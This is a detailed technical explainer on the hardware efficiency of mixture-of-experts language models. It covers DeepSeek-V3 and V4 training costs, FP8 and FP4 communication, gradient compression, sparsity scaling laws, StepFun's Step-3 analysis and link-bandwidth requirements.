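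The MFU was 43.7% when attention was counted as if every token were compared with every other token in the sequence. A language model compares each token only with itself and earlier ones, which is about half as much work. The MFU was 38.9% when only that work was counted, which Zhao and colleagues call the causal count.

Both percentages are relative to the H800's BF16 peak, but V3 did most of its matrix multiplication in FP8, which has twice the peak. Relative to the FP8 peak, they would be about 22% and 19%. Both percentages also include all 132 processing units in the peak, although only 112 remained for computation. Counting only those 112 would raise the first figure from 43.7% to about 52% of the BF16 peak.

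The full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours:

- 2.664 million for pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens
- 119,000 for extending the context from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens
- 5,000 for post-training

The figures in DeepSeek's two papers agree. At 272.8 billion tokens a day, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours on 2,048 accelerators. Each accelerator processed about 1,540 tokens per second. At 250 billion operations per token, that is 385 TFLOP/s, which matches the speed Zhao and colleagues report for the causal count. This agreement makes a simple error unlikely, but it is not independent confirmation because both papers come from DeepSeek.

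DeepSeek also reports that it never had to return to an earlier version of the model because of a training failure, so it did not have to repeat any training steps. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total training cost was $5.576 million. This covers only the final training run, not the earlier research and smaller experiments on architecture, algorithms and data.

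## Sending fewer bits between chips

Besides sending fewer copies of each token and overlapping transfers with computation, developers can send each number in fewer bits. The chips then have to convert the numbers, and the rounding can make the trained model worse. How much the numbers can be rounded without harming training depends on what data the chips are sending.

### Activations, weights and gradients

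Expert and pipeline parallelism send activations between chips in the forward pass and their gradients in the backward pass. A rounding error in an activation affects one training step, and the next step computes new activations. The main danger is outliers, because a few activations can be thousands of times larger than the rest, and a format with few bits can't represent both the large and small values accurately.

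When ZeRO divides a model's weights among accelerators, the accelerators send each other working copies of the weights. The accelerator that updates a weight keeps a 32-bit version of it, so rounding errors in the copies do not build up from step to step.

In data parallelism, chips send each other weight gradients, and the changes these make to the weights stay in the model. Random rounding errors mostly cancel out over many steps, but if the rounding favours one direction, errors accumulate.

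### FP8 for dispatch, BF16 for combine

When training V3, DeepSeek dispatches token vectors to the experts in FP8. An expert's first matrix multiplication takes FP8 inputs anyway, so rounding the vectors before sending them adds no extra error. The combine step, which returns the experts' results, stays in BF16. Those results go into the vector that all later layers read, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* counts this step among the critical parts of training that need the higher precision. The backward pass also uses FP8 on the way to the experts and BF16 on the way back.

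A vector of 7,168 numbers takes 14.3 KB in BF16 and about 7.4 KB in FP8, including the scales described below. FP8 therefore reduces dispatch traffic by almost half, but reduces the total traffic for dispatch and combine by only about a quarter.

### One scale for every 128 numbers

DeepSeek's FP8 format can represent numbers up to 448. Its values are closer together near zero, but below 1/64 the spacing stays at 1/512. Before converting a set of numbers, the software scales them all so that the largest becomes 448.

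Suppose a token's vector contains one outlier of 448, and all its other numbers are 0.01 or smaller. If the whole vector shares one scale, that scale is 1, and the small numbers land where FP8 is least accurate. If a group of small numbers has its own scale, 44,800, they keep most of their accuracy:

| Original number | After FP8, one scale for the vector | After FP8, own scale for the group |
|---|---|---|
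| 0.0100 | 0.0098 | 0.0100 |
| 0.0030 | 0.0039 | 0.0029 |
| 0.0008 | 0 | 0.0008 |

DeepSeek uses a separate scale for every 128 numbers in a token's vector. An outlier then reduces the precision of only the 127 other numbers in its group, instead of all 7,167 others in the vector.

DeepSeek uses one scale per 128 × 128 block of weights. When it also used 128 × 128 blocks in calculating the gradients of activations, a 16-billion-parameter model diverged during a training run of about 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek suspects that these gradients vary too much between tokens for 128 tokens to share a scale.

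FP8 multiplication on the H800 also loses precision because the chip keeps only about 14 bits when it adds up the products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached almost 2%. DeepSeek therefore moves the partial sum to a 32-bit register after every 128 products.

### How closely FP8 training matches BF16

DeepSeek trained two models in both formats, one with 16 billion parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens and one with 230 billion on about 0.9 trillion. The loss, the prediction error that training tries to reduce, differed by less than 0.25% between the formats, which DeepSeek considers within the normal random variation of training.

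These runs used less than a tenth as many tokens as V3's 14.8 trillion, so they can't rule out a problem that appears later in training. A similar loss doesn't guarantee that the models are equally good at every task. The FP8 versions also did their arithmetic in FP8, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of FP8 dispatch.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, found similar results. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) reports consistent loss between FP8 and BF16 for a 35-billion-parameter model trained from scratch and a 176-billion-parameter model trained further from a checkpoint. ByteDance also tried FP8 for the exchanges in tensor parallelism. Lowering the precision alone made the loss differ from BF16 training, so its engineers used finer-grained scaling factors and did the sums in 32 bits.

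### The cost of conversion

Compression saves time only if

bytes saved ÷ link bandwidth > conversion time

To convert one of V3's token vectors to FP8, an H800 must read 14.3 KB from memory and write 7.4 KB, which takes at least 6 nanoseconds. Sending the smaller vector saves more time on slower links, about 140 nanoseconds on a 50 GB/s network card and 35 on the H800's faster NVLink. However, compression saves no time if the exchange already overlaps entirely with computation.

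More elaborate formats can cost too much to convert. Zhao and colleagues tried to shrink combine with a format called LogFMT, which stores logarithms. For each group of 128 numbers, the software takes the logarithms of their absolute values, finds the smallest and largest, and divides the range between them into equal steps:

step = (largest − smallest) ÷ (2ⁿ⁻¹ − 2)

Here n is the number of bits. The software stores each number as a sign and a position on this scale, with one code reserved for zero. With 8 bits, the scale has 126 steps. If the largest number in a group is 1,000 times the smallest, neighbouring values are 5.6% apart, compared with 7–12.5% over most of FP8's range. The advantage disappears when a group covers a much wider range.

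Zhao and colleagues found that the software had to round to the nearest value by comparing the original numbers, not their logarithms. The midpoint between two logarithms corresponds to a number below the midpoint between the two original values, so rounding by logarithm would push results upwards on average.

The researchers tested LogFMT on dense models of about 7 billion parameters. Dense models have no combine step, so they imitated one by rounding the outputs that each layer adds to the token's vector. At 8 bits, LogFMT gave better training accuracy than either of the two common FP8 formats. At 10 bits, it performed about as well as BF16.

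But the H800 cannot multiply numbers in LogFMT, so it must convert them back to FP8 or BF16. It calculates logarithms and exponentials too slowly for this, and the conversion uses too many registers, the processor's small working stores. Building the conversion into the exchange added 50–100% overhead. At 100%, this cancels the gain from halving the bytes, and DeepSeek dropped the format. Zhao and colleagues recommend that future chips include hardware to compress and decompress data. DeepSeek still used BF16 for combine in V4.

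Even standard formats can require repeated conversions, because the backward pass reads activations in a different direction, which changes which numbers share a scale. *FP8-Flow-MoE* (2025) describes how training software typically converts FP8 activations back to a longer format and then rounds them again in new groups. DeepSeek limits the added rounding error for some activations by using only powers of two as scales.

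Needing two copies of the weights can cancel the savings from sending them in fewer bits. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, FP8 weights normally take half as many bytes to send as BF16 weights. With MXFP8, a version of FP8 in which smaller groups of values share a scaling factor, accelerators would need one copy for the forward pass and another for the backward pass. Two copies at one byte per weight are as large as one BF16 copy, so Nvidia's Megatron Core sends BF16 instead.

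### Compressing gradients

Researchers began compressing gradients long before the current models. Microsoft's 1-bit SGD (2014) reduced each gradient value to a single bit. Each accelerator added the rounding error to its next gradient, so later steps could correct for it. 1-bit Adam (2021) adapted this idea to the Adam optimiser. PowerSGD (2019) approximates a gradient matrix by the product of two thin ones. For example, it can replace an 8,000 × 8,000 matrix with an 8,000 × 4 matrix and a 4 × 8,000 matrix, which reduces 64 million numbers to 64,000.

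1-bit Adam assumes that every accelerator has the full optimiser state, whereas ZeRO divides it. In 2023 Wang, Rajbhandari and colleagues published ZeRO++, which reduces the traffic between servers in three ways:

- It sends weights as 8-bit integers in the forward pass, which halves that traffic.
- It keeps a second copy of the weights inside each server, so the backward pass needs no weights from other servers.
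- It sends gradients as 4-bit integers, a quarter of their usual size.

Together these cut traffic to a quarter and raised throughput by up to 2.16 times on 384 GPUs, with a negligible effect on accuracy. But the second copy would not fit on an eight-H800 server for a model as large as V3, whose BF16 weights take 1.3 TB, about twice the server's memory. Developers can also exchange gradients less often, which is most useful when links are very slow.

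Accelerators often add up their gradients by forming a ring and passing along a running sum, to which each adds its own gradient. If they round the sum to BF16 after every addition, small contributions can disappear. For example, if 1,000 accelerators each add 1, the sum gets stuck at 256, because the next BF16 number is 258 and 257 rounds back to 256.

ZeRO++ avoids this by having each accelerator collect the gradients for its own slice of the model from all the accelerators, then convert them back to a longer format before adding them. *LoCo* (2024) follows the same order with its low-bit gradients. ByteDance halves the traffic by sending gradients in BF16 instead of 32 bits, but still adds them in 32 bits. In its test on a 7-billion-parameter MoE model, the loss was nearly identical to that with 32-bit exchange.

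*DeepSeek-V4* describes this method for the gradients of V4's experts, with the addition of stochastic rounding. If a number x lies between two neighbouring BF16 values a and b, the software rounds it up to b with probability

(x − a) ÷ (b − a)

and otherwise down to a. Just above 1, BF16 values are 1/128 apart, so ordinary rounding always turns 1.002 into 1. Stochastic rounding turns it into 1.0078 about 26% of the time, which makes the average 1.002. Each result is less accurate, but the errors have no preferred direction and tend to cancel when the accelerator adds the gradients in 32 bits. DeepSeek chose BF16 after finding that Muon's main calculation remained stable in that format.

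### Training and sending in FP4

FP4 can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Nvidia's version, NVFP4, therefore has a scale for every 16 numbers. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia's engineers found stochastic rounding essential for gradients but harmful in the forward pass, where it only increases the error. They also used a transformation that spreads outliers over neighbouring numbers.

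Nvidia has since used NVFP4 to train a much larger model, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). To check the effect on quality, its engineers copied the model at three points during training and continued each copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compares smaller models trained in NVFP4 with models trained entirely in BF16.

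| Model | Training tokens | Compared with | How much higher the FP4 loss was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters | 10 trillion | FP8 | Under 1% for most of training, just over 1.5% at the end |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550 billion (MoE) | 20 trillion | BF16 continuations | Under 0.4% on average |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | Under 1.2% |
| 30 billion (MoE) | 1 trillion | BF16 | Under 0.81% |

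These gaps are larger than the 0.25% DeepSeek found for FP8, but they may matter little in practice. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 62.62% for its FP8 counterpart, although it did somewhat worse at coding. The comparison for Nemotron 3 Ultra is less direct, because even the BF16 copies were trained mostly in FP4.

In all four models, at least about 15% of the layers stayed in a longer format. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model in FP4, training diverged after more than 300 billion tokens. The ranking of FP4 methods took well over 150 billion tokens to settle, and some of the weaker methods looked better at first. Short tests can therefore miss problems with low precision.

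FP4 arithmetic does not by itself reduce traffic between chips. In its 2025 method, Nvidia keeps weight gradients in 32 bits and tensor-parallel sums in BF16, and leaves FP4 communication to future work. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, FP4 multiplication is two to three times as fast as FP8, so the links have less time to carry the same data.

Engineers at Zhejiang Lab in China did the reverse and sent data in FP4 on GPUs that have no FP4 arithmetic, the Hopper generation that includes the H800. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes dispatching tokens in FP4 and converting them to FP8 for the experts' calculations. Including scales, this takes 0.53 bytes per number instead of the 1.03 for FP8. Combine stays in BF16. The backward pass stays in FP8 because the extra conversions would take more time than the smaller messages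 would save.

For a 671-billion-parameter model, throughput rose by 12.5%, from 1,157 to 1,302 tokens per second per GPU, and training progressed as well as with FP8. But expert traffic over the forward and backward passes fell by only about 8%, which could speed up training by at most 9% even if all the training time were spent exchanging data. The rest of the gain probably comes from storing activations in FP4, which saved 11.8 GB of memory per GPU. Both speeds are below the 1,540 tokens per second that DeepSeek reached with V3, so a better-tuned system might gain less.

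### Compression without rounding

Lossless compression does not risk accuracy, but it takes time. *CIERA* (2026) uses the fact that the exponents of an MoE model's weights, which set each weight's rough size, rarely change between training steps. Accelerators can reuse the exponents they already have and still recover every weight exactly. The speed-up shrinks sharply on dense models, where most of the weights are not worth compressing. *ZipCCL* (2026) compresses gradients without loss, but whether this is faster than an ordinary exchange depends on the cluster.

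Another option is to send fewer numbers. A token's vector changes little from one layer to the next, so the method in *Communicate the Change* (Liu, Gala et al., 2026) sends a full vector only every few layers and a compressed difference in between. Adapting an existing 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to work this way when answering users cut traffic between servers by 58% and raised throughput by 22.6%, but lowered the average score on 18 benchmarks by 3.8 percentage points. Sending the compressed data in FP8 did not lower scores further.

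## Choosing the size of a mixture-of-experts model

When developers choose a model's dimensions, they also decide how much data it will store and send. In an MoE model, the total parameters determine how much memory the weights need, the active parameters determine how much arithmetic each token takes, and the number of experts per token determines how much traffic crosses the links. An expert's width (how many numbers it computes before its last matrix) determines how much arithmetic it does for each vector it receives.

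A developer can change the number of experts per token and their width without changing the total or active parameters. For example, a layer could have 64 experts and use 2 per token, or have 256 experts a quarter as wide and use 8. The second option lets the router choose among about 400 trillion sets of experts instead of 2,016, so the experts can specialise more. But it can also mean sending four times as many vectors, and its smaller multiplications run less efficiently.

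| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Experts per layer | Used per token | Share of experts used | Expert width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 256 | 8 | 3.5% | 2,048 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 384 | 8 | 2.3% | 2,048† |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 256 | 6 | 2.7% | 2,048 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 384 | 6 | 1.8% | 3,072 |
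| Step-3 | 316 billion | 38 billion | 48† | 3† | 8.2% | 5,120† |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 117 billion† | 5.1 billion† | 128† | 4† | 3.1% | 2,880† |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 400 billion† | 17 billion† | 128† | 1† | 1.6% | 8,192† |

† A commonly reported figure.

Every model in the table except gpt-oss-120b also has one shared expert that processes all tokens, and the share of experts used includes it.

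Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its design is close to V3's, but it has 50% more experts and, as *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) points out, only 64 attention heads to V3's 128. Having fewer heads is why K2 has fewer active parameters than V3 despite having more in total. StepFun's *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025) counts 12.3 billion operations per token for the matrices around K2's attention and 22.8 billion for those around V3's. At two operations per weight, the difference is about 5 billion parameters. The two models do the same amount of feed-forward arithmetic per token.

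Moonshot's later Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but the announcement did not give the number of active ones. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot said it trained K3 about 2.5 times as efficiently as the model's predecessor. It credited a sparser MoE design (one that uses a smaller share of its experts) and new attention, training and data methods, so the effect of sparsity alone is unknown. SK Telecom's A.X K2 stayed closer to V3's proportions, with 688 billion total and 33 billion active parameters (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026).

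### The batch that keeps experts busy

An expert with P weights does 2P operations for each token it receives. If each weight takes b bytes, the processor reads P × b bytes to load the expert, however many tokens are waiting for it. Arithmetic takes as long as reading when the number of tokens per expert is

(peak speed ÷ memory bandwidth) × b ÷ 2

Dividing this by the fraction of experts that the router picks gives the batch for the whole layer. StepFun uses the same formula.

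An H800 can do 591 FP8 operations per byte it reads from memory. V3's weights take one byte each, so each expert needs 295 tokens and the batch is about 9,400 tokens, the same as in the earlier BF16 calculation. V4-Pro's router picks one in 64 experts, which would double the batch, but DeepSeek stores the experts in FP4. The processor then reads half as many bytes but still calculates at FP8 speed, so each expert needs only 148 tokens and the batch is again about 9,400.

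| Model | Experts the router picks | Bytes per expert weight | Batch needed on an H800 | Batch needed on an H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-3 | 1 in 16 | 1 | 4,700 | 600 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1 in 43 | ½ | 6,300 | 800 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 in 32 | 1 | 9,400 | 1,200 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 in 64 | ½ | 9,400 | 1,200 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 in 48 | 1 | 14,200 | 1,800 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 in 128 | 1 | 37,800 | 4,700 |

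These batch sizes were calculated from the chips' stated peaks and the models' dimensions, not reported by the developers. They assume that the router spreads tokens evenly and that the experts calculate in 8 bits. They leave out the scales stored with FP4 weights, which would add about 6% to the two V4 rows.

The caches of all the conversations in a decode batch also have to fit in memory. On V3, the caches of 9,400 conversations of 5,000 tokens each take 3.3 TB in BF16, as much as 41 H800s can hold. On V4-Pro, whose compressed cache takes about 5 KB per token, the same conversations take roughly 0.3 TB, including the sliding windows. The smaller cache therefore makes it much easier to serve a sparser model efficiently.

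### Expert weights in four bits

About 1.55 trillion of V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters are in experts, based on its published dimensions. Storing the experts in FP4 shrinks the model from 1.6 TB to about 870 GB, so it fits on two eight-GPU H800 servers instead of three. OpenAI had already used the same 4-bit format for the experts in gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025.

According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company introduced FP4 during post-training so that the model could adjust to the rounding. The optimiser keeps 32-bit weights. In each step, the software rounds these weights to FP4, converts them to FP8 and uses the FP8 values for the calculations. The gradients then update the 32-bit weights directly.

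Converting FP4 weights to FP8 adds no further error if the FP4 scales within each FP8 block are similar enough. Each group of 32 FP4 weights has its own scale, while DeepSeek's FP8 training uses one scale for each block of 128 × 128 weights. FP8 has a much wider range than FP4, so the FP8 values can represent the differences between the groups' scales. The definitions of the two formats imply that the conversion is exact as long as the largest FP4 scale in a block is at most 16,384 times the smallest. DeepSeek checked that its weights meet this condition, so it could keep its FP8 training software unchanged.

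Current chips multiply FP4 by FP8 no faster than FP8 by FP8, so for now FP4 saves memory and memory bandwidth but not arithmetic. DeepSeek estimates that future hardware could make the mixed multiplication a third more efficient.

### Scaling laws for sparsity

Researchers use scaling laws to help choose a model's dimensions. These formulas are fitted to many small training runs and predict the loss of larger ones. The best sparsity depends on what the researchers hold fixed.

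*Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar et al., 2025) found that, for a fixed total number of parameters, the best sparsity falls as the training compute budget grows. A dense model of that size would use so much arithmetic per token that it could train on only a few tokens with a small budget. A larger budget allows more active parameters.

Ludziejewski and colleagues (2025) studied how to choose the number of experts under a memory budget. In more than 280 runs with models of up to 5 billion parameters, they found that extra experts reduced the loss for the same arithmetic per token but took up more memory, so the best number depends on the memory available. They also argue that an MoE model can make better use of memory than a dense model of the same total size, because it needs less arithmetic per token and can therefore train on more data with the same compute.

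Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters for *Towards Greater Leverage*. They measured efficiency leverage, the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute an MoE model needs. In one series, they kept the arithmetic per token constant and varied the number of experts from 2 to 256. The loss fell each time they reduced the share of experts used per token, down to 0.8%, the lowest share they tested.

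For a training run of 10²² operations with experts of the best width, their fitted formula comes to roughly

leverage = (A + 0.016)^−0.65

where A is the share of experts used. With A at 3.1%, the leverage is 7.2. Halving A raises it to 9.4, so doubling the number of experts, and with it most of the model's memory, reduces the compute for the same loss by just under a quarter. Larger training budgets increase the leverage, because the exponent grows from 0.65 by about 0.08 for every tenfold increase in compute.

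To test the formula, Tian and colleagues trained two models on the same trillion tokens: Ling-mini-beta, which has 17.5 billion parameters and uses 0.85 billion per token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. Ling-mini-beta used about a seventh of the arithmetic, yet reached a lower loss and did slightly better on benchmarks. But its weights take up almost three times as much memory, and efficiency leverage does not take memory into account.

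Moonshot ran a similar test for K2. The online notes *kimi K2* report that using one expert in 48 took 1.69 times less arithmetic than using one in 8 for the same loss, but only 1.15 times less than using one in 32, as V3 does. Moonshot stopped at 48 because even sparser models would have been harder to run.

### When the budget is hours on a cluster

These laws count operations, but a developer pays for hours on a cluster, and a sparse model can take longer to do the same number of operations. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) measured this effect at Amazon in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*. They fitted a scaling law to about 150 MoE training runs and combined it with a model of training speed based on measured calculation and transfer times on Nvidia B200s.

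The sparsest model always performed best for a fixed number of operations, as in Ant Group's tests, but a less sparse model was best for a fixed number of GPU-hours. That model used between 3.7% and 8.5% of its parameters for each token across clusters of 128 to 1,024 B200s and runs of 10 to 40 days, with no clear trend as the budget grew. V3 uses 5.5% and V4-Flash 4.6%, while K2 and V4-Pro use about 3.1%, just below that range.

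For a 20-day training run on 256 B200 GPUs, the best model had 96 experts per layer, and each token used two of them. It had about 330 billion parameters, of which 14.5 billion were active for each token. Another candidate could do 58% more useful arithmetic in the same time because it had fewer, wider experts, but its predicted loss was higher. The best model therefore neither uses the fewest operations to reach its loss nor keeps the processors busiest.

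Sarkar and colleagues also trained four models, two of which show the effect of expert width. Both had 128 experts per layer and used two per token. The one with narrow experts had 126 billion parameters, and the other, with experts twice as wide, had 250 billion. For much of the run, the smaller model had the lower loss for a given number of operations. When the researchers compared them by hardware time instead, the larger model moved ahead much earlier, because it used the chips about 1.2 times as efficiently.

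The exact optimum is less certain. The 20-day prediction extrapolates to 150 times the compute of the largest run behind the scaling law. The predicted MFU of the best model is only 12%, compared with about 40% for V3 on H800s. Sarkar and colleagues link the penalty for narrow experts to the software they modelled. If developers overlap communication between experts with computation as effectively as DeepSeek does, the best model is probably sparser than predicted.

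Hardware also affects the best width of an expert. Tian and colleagues found the lowest loss when experts were 17% to 25% as wide as the token vector, provided the router balanced the load well. In most of the cases Sarkar and colleagues considered, the best width was 62.5%. DeepSeek has moved towards wider experts, which do more arithmetic for each vector sent. V3's experts are 29% as wide as the token vector, compared with 43% for V4-Pro and 50% for V4-Flash.

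### Step-3 and the argument against too much sparsity

StepFun designed Step-3 to make decoding cheap. Like the MegaScale-Infer system, it runs attention and feed-forward layers on separate GPUs. It processes three batches at once, with one in attention, one in transit between GPUs and one in the experts. Giving each user 20 tokens per second allows 50 milliseconds per token, so each of the three stages has 16.6 milliseconds in total across all layers.

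This sets a lower limit on S, the share of experts that a token uses. The derivation has three steps:

1. To keep the processors busy with one-byte weights, the experts need a batch of at least B = peak speed ÷ (2 × S × memory bandwidth).
2. Sending B vectors of H numbers to the experts at one byte per number, and back at two, takes 3 × H × B ÷ link bandwidth.
3. In a model with L layers, this must take no more than 16.6 milliseconds ÷ L.

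Together these give

S ≥ H × L × peak speed ÷ (memory bandwidth × link bandwidth × 11.1 ms)

The limit rises with the chip's arithmetic speed and falls with its memory bandwidth and link bandwidth. For a model with 61 layers and vectors of 7,168 numbers, which describes both V3 and Step-3, StepFun calculates:

| Accelerator | Network cards per server | Smallest share of experts |
|---|---|---|
| H800 | 8 × 400 gigabits per second | 5.8% |
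| Ascend 910B | 8 × 200 | 3.4% |
| A800 | 8 × 200 | 3.1% |
| H20 | 8 × 400 | 0.7% |

V3 uses 3.5% of its experts per token, so by this measure it is too sparse for the H800s that DeepSeek used to train and serve it. StepFun calculates that V3 would have to use 14 experts per token instead of 8 to keep the processors busy. It argues that the additional experts would hardly raise the cost of decoding, so DeepSeek may have given up some quality for almost no savings. K2 and Llama 4 Maverick are further below the limit. In practice, network cards deliver about 40 GB/s instead of 50, which raises the limit to 7.3%. StepFun chose about 8% for Step-3.

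Step-3 produced up to 4,039 tokens per second per GPU on 32 Hopper GPUs with 4,096 tokens of context. DeepSeek's published figure for V3 is 2,324, measured on 128 GPUs, but Step-3 has less than half as many parameters and ran attention in FP8, while V3 used BF16. StepFun estimates that a version of Step-3 with more than 600 billion total parameters, but no more active ones, would produce 3,291, a 19% loss from the added sparsity. If it also ran attention in BF16, it would produce an estimated 2,880, still 24% more than V3.

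Other developers have found ways around the limit. The derivation assumes that every server with experts receives every token. DeepSeek spread V3's experts over 18 servers, and eight experts chosen at random are on 6.6 of them on average, so each server receives only 37% of the tokens. This lowers the limit to about 2.1%, which is below V3's share and just below K2's. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes serving K2 similarly on 128 H200s. StepFun acknowledges this method but points out that spreading the experts so widely makes uneven routing a bigger problem. DeepSeek also restricted how many servers a token could reach, which StepFun expects to limit what the model can express. K2 and V4 have no such restriction.

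DeepSeek's later choices also change the result of StepFun's formula. FP4 weights halve the limit because the experts need a smaller batch. V4-Flash also has fewer layers and shorter vectors than V3, which brings its limit on an H800 down to about 1.2%. It uses 2.7% of its experts, so it meets StepFun's condition without spreading them over many servers. V4-Pro uses 1.8%, which is below its limit of 2.9%, so it still needs many servers. Faster links lower the limit much further. Eight GPUs in a GB200 rack can together receive 7,200 GB/s over NVLink, compared with 400 GB/s for an H800 server's network cards. That would put the limit for V3 at about 0.3%. StepFun plans sparser models once it has better links.

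StepFun's estimates suggest that attention affects cost more than sparsity does. With 32,000 tokens of context on H800s, it puts the cost of V3's attention at $0.197 per million tokens and that of the feed-forward layers at $0.014. It warns that excessive sparsity could double or triple the feed-forward cost, but even $0.042 would be about a fifth of the cost of attention. Step-3's advantage at that length comes mainly from its attention, in which 64 heads share one key and one value. This design keeps the cache slightly smaller than V3's and needs less than a quarter of the arithmetic per token of context.

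Using more experts per token would also make training more expensive. With 14 experts per token, V3 would have about 52 billion active parameters instead of 37 billion, and training would take roughly 40% more arithmetic. StepFun notes this conflict when it compares Step-3 with Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE. Pangu has 16.5 billion active parameters and costs less than half as much to train as Step-3, but more to decode. A developer that trains often and serves few users should therefore choose a sparser model than a developer with heavy traffic and small groups of servers.

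### Lookup tables in main memory

A server's main memory is cheaper than HBM, but keeping the experts there would be slow for a single user, because the router chooses experts only when a token arrives at the layer. V4-Pro uses six routed experts in each of 61 layers, which amounts to about 13 GB of FP4 weights per token. Fetching them over a 64 GB/s connection would take 0.2 seconds.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (DeepSeek, 2026) proposes moving some of a model's stored knowledge into a form that suits main memory better. Its module, Engram, uses a fixed formula to turn the last two or three tokens into row numbers in large tables of learned vectors. The model reads those rows, weights them by how well they fit the context and adds them to the token's vector. A larger table stores more without adding arithmetic, because the model still reads the same number of rows per token.

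The row numbers depend only on the text, so the software can compute them before the first layer starts. It can then fetch the rows from main memory while the accelerator computes earlier layers, and a few rows take far less space than an expert. The researchers kept a 100-billion-parameter table in main memory this way and lost less than 3% of throughput.

Engram-27B and an ordinary MoE model both have 27 billion parameters and use the same arithmetic per token, but Engram-27B has fewer experts and uses the saved parameters, about 6 billion, for lookup tables. After the same amount of training compute, it scored 3.4 points higher than the ordinary model on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and did better on every measure of long-text performance. Engram-40B has 18.5 billion parameters in its tables and needs no more arithmetic than Engram-27B.

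These models are far smaller than V4, which does not include Engram. *DeepSeek-V4* names lookup modules like it as a direction for future models. In its first three layers, V4 chooses experts by a fixed formula based only on the token, so the software can also compute those choices in advance.

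## How much link bandwidth DeepSeek-V4 needs

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's experts are 50% wider than V3's, so they do more arithmetic for every vector that crosses a link. *DeepSeek-V4* uses this relationship to derive a condition on link bandwidth. An accelerator that meets it can, in principle, do all its communication with the experts during computation, so a faster link would not speed up the layer.

### The condition

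Let C be an accelerator's peak speed and B its link bandwidth. Sending takes no longer than calculating if

C ÷ B ≤ operations ÷ bytes sent

DeepSeek counts both for one token at one expert. If the token's vector has h numbers and the expert is d wide, the expert has three matrices of h × d weights. Each weight requires a multiplication and an addition, which makes 6hd operations. Dispatch sends h numbers in FP8 and combine returns h numbers in BF16, which makes 3h bytes. The limit is therefore

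6hd ÷ 3h = 2d

The length of the vector cancels out, and the number of experts doesn't matter. V4-Pro's experts are 3,072 wide, so its limit is 6,144 operations per byte, and each GB/s of link bandwidth supports about 6.1 TFLOP/s of arithmetic. V3 and V4-Flash have experts 2,048 wide and a limit of 4,096, so they need 1.5 times as much bandwidth on the same chip.

The table applies the condition to particular chips, which DeepSeek does not do. It covers V4-Pro and uses the FP8 peaks (INT8 for the Ascend) and one-way bandwidths given earlier.

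| Accelerator | Bandwidth needed (GB/s) | Scale-up bandwidth (GB/s) | Operations per byte, scale-up | Operations per byte, one 50 GB/s network card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | 322 | 450 | 4,400 | 39,600 |
| H800 | 322 | 200 | 9,900 | 39,600 |
| H20 | 48 | 450 | 660 | 5,900 |
| GB200 | 814 | 900 | 5,600 | 100,000 |
| Ascend 910 (2024) | 244 | 392 | 3,800 | 30,000 |

Only the H800 exceeds the limit of 6,144 over its scale-up links, where its exchanges would take 1.6 times as long as the experts' arithmetic. Over a single network card, exchanges would take 6.4 times as long as the arithmetic on an H100 or H800. The H20 stays just within the limit over a network card because its arithmetic is so slow.

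Many servers have less network bandwidth than the table assumes. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) describes a cluster in which eight H20s share about 100 GB/s. Each chip's share is 12.5 GB/s, or one byte for every 23,700 operations, so even these slow chips miss the limit by a factor of almost four.

### What changes the result in practice

Processors rarely reach their peak speed, which makes the condition easier to meet, but links don't reach theirs either, which makes it harder. At its peak bandwidth, the H800's NVLink could keep up with experts running at up to 62% of peak speed. At the 160 GB/s that DeepSeek gets from it, the limit falls to 50%. *OverlapAdvisor* (Ding, Qian and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in one MoE layer running DeepSeek's code on GB200s, the matrix multiplications ran at 58% of peak and NVLink at 60%, so the ratio of compute to bandwidth was nearly the same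 as at peak.

In decode, small batches leave more time for each token's exchanges because the processor has to read all of an expert's weights even for a few tokens. An H800 takes about 10 microseconds to read one of V4-Pro's FP4 experts. In that time, a network card can carry the exchanges for about 23 tokens per expert, and NVLink can carry them for about 92. But with so few tokens, the fixed delay of each message matters more.

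The condition also leaves out some computation that can hide traffic, and it assumes that every vector leaves the accelerator. If the accelerator also computes something of width s for each token, and each token uses k routed experts, the limit becomes

(2d + 2s ÷ k) ÷ share of vectors that leave the accelerator

In V4-Pro, each token uses six routed experts plus a shared expert, which adds a width of 3,072. If the experts are spread evenly over eight accelerators, one vector in eight stays on its own accelerator. Together, the shared expert and the reduced traffic raise the limit to 8,192, which is still below the H800's 9,900.

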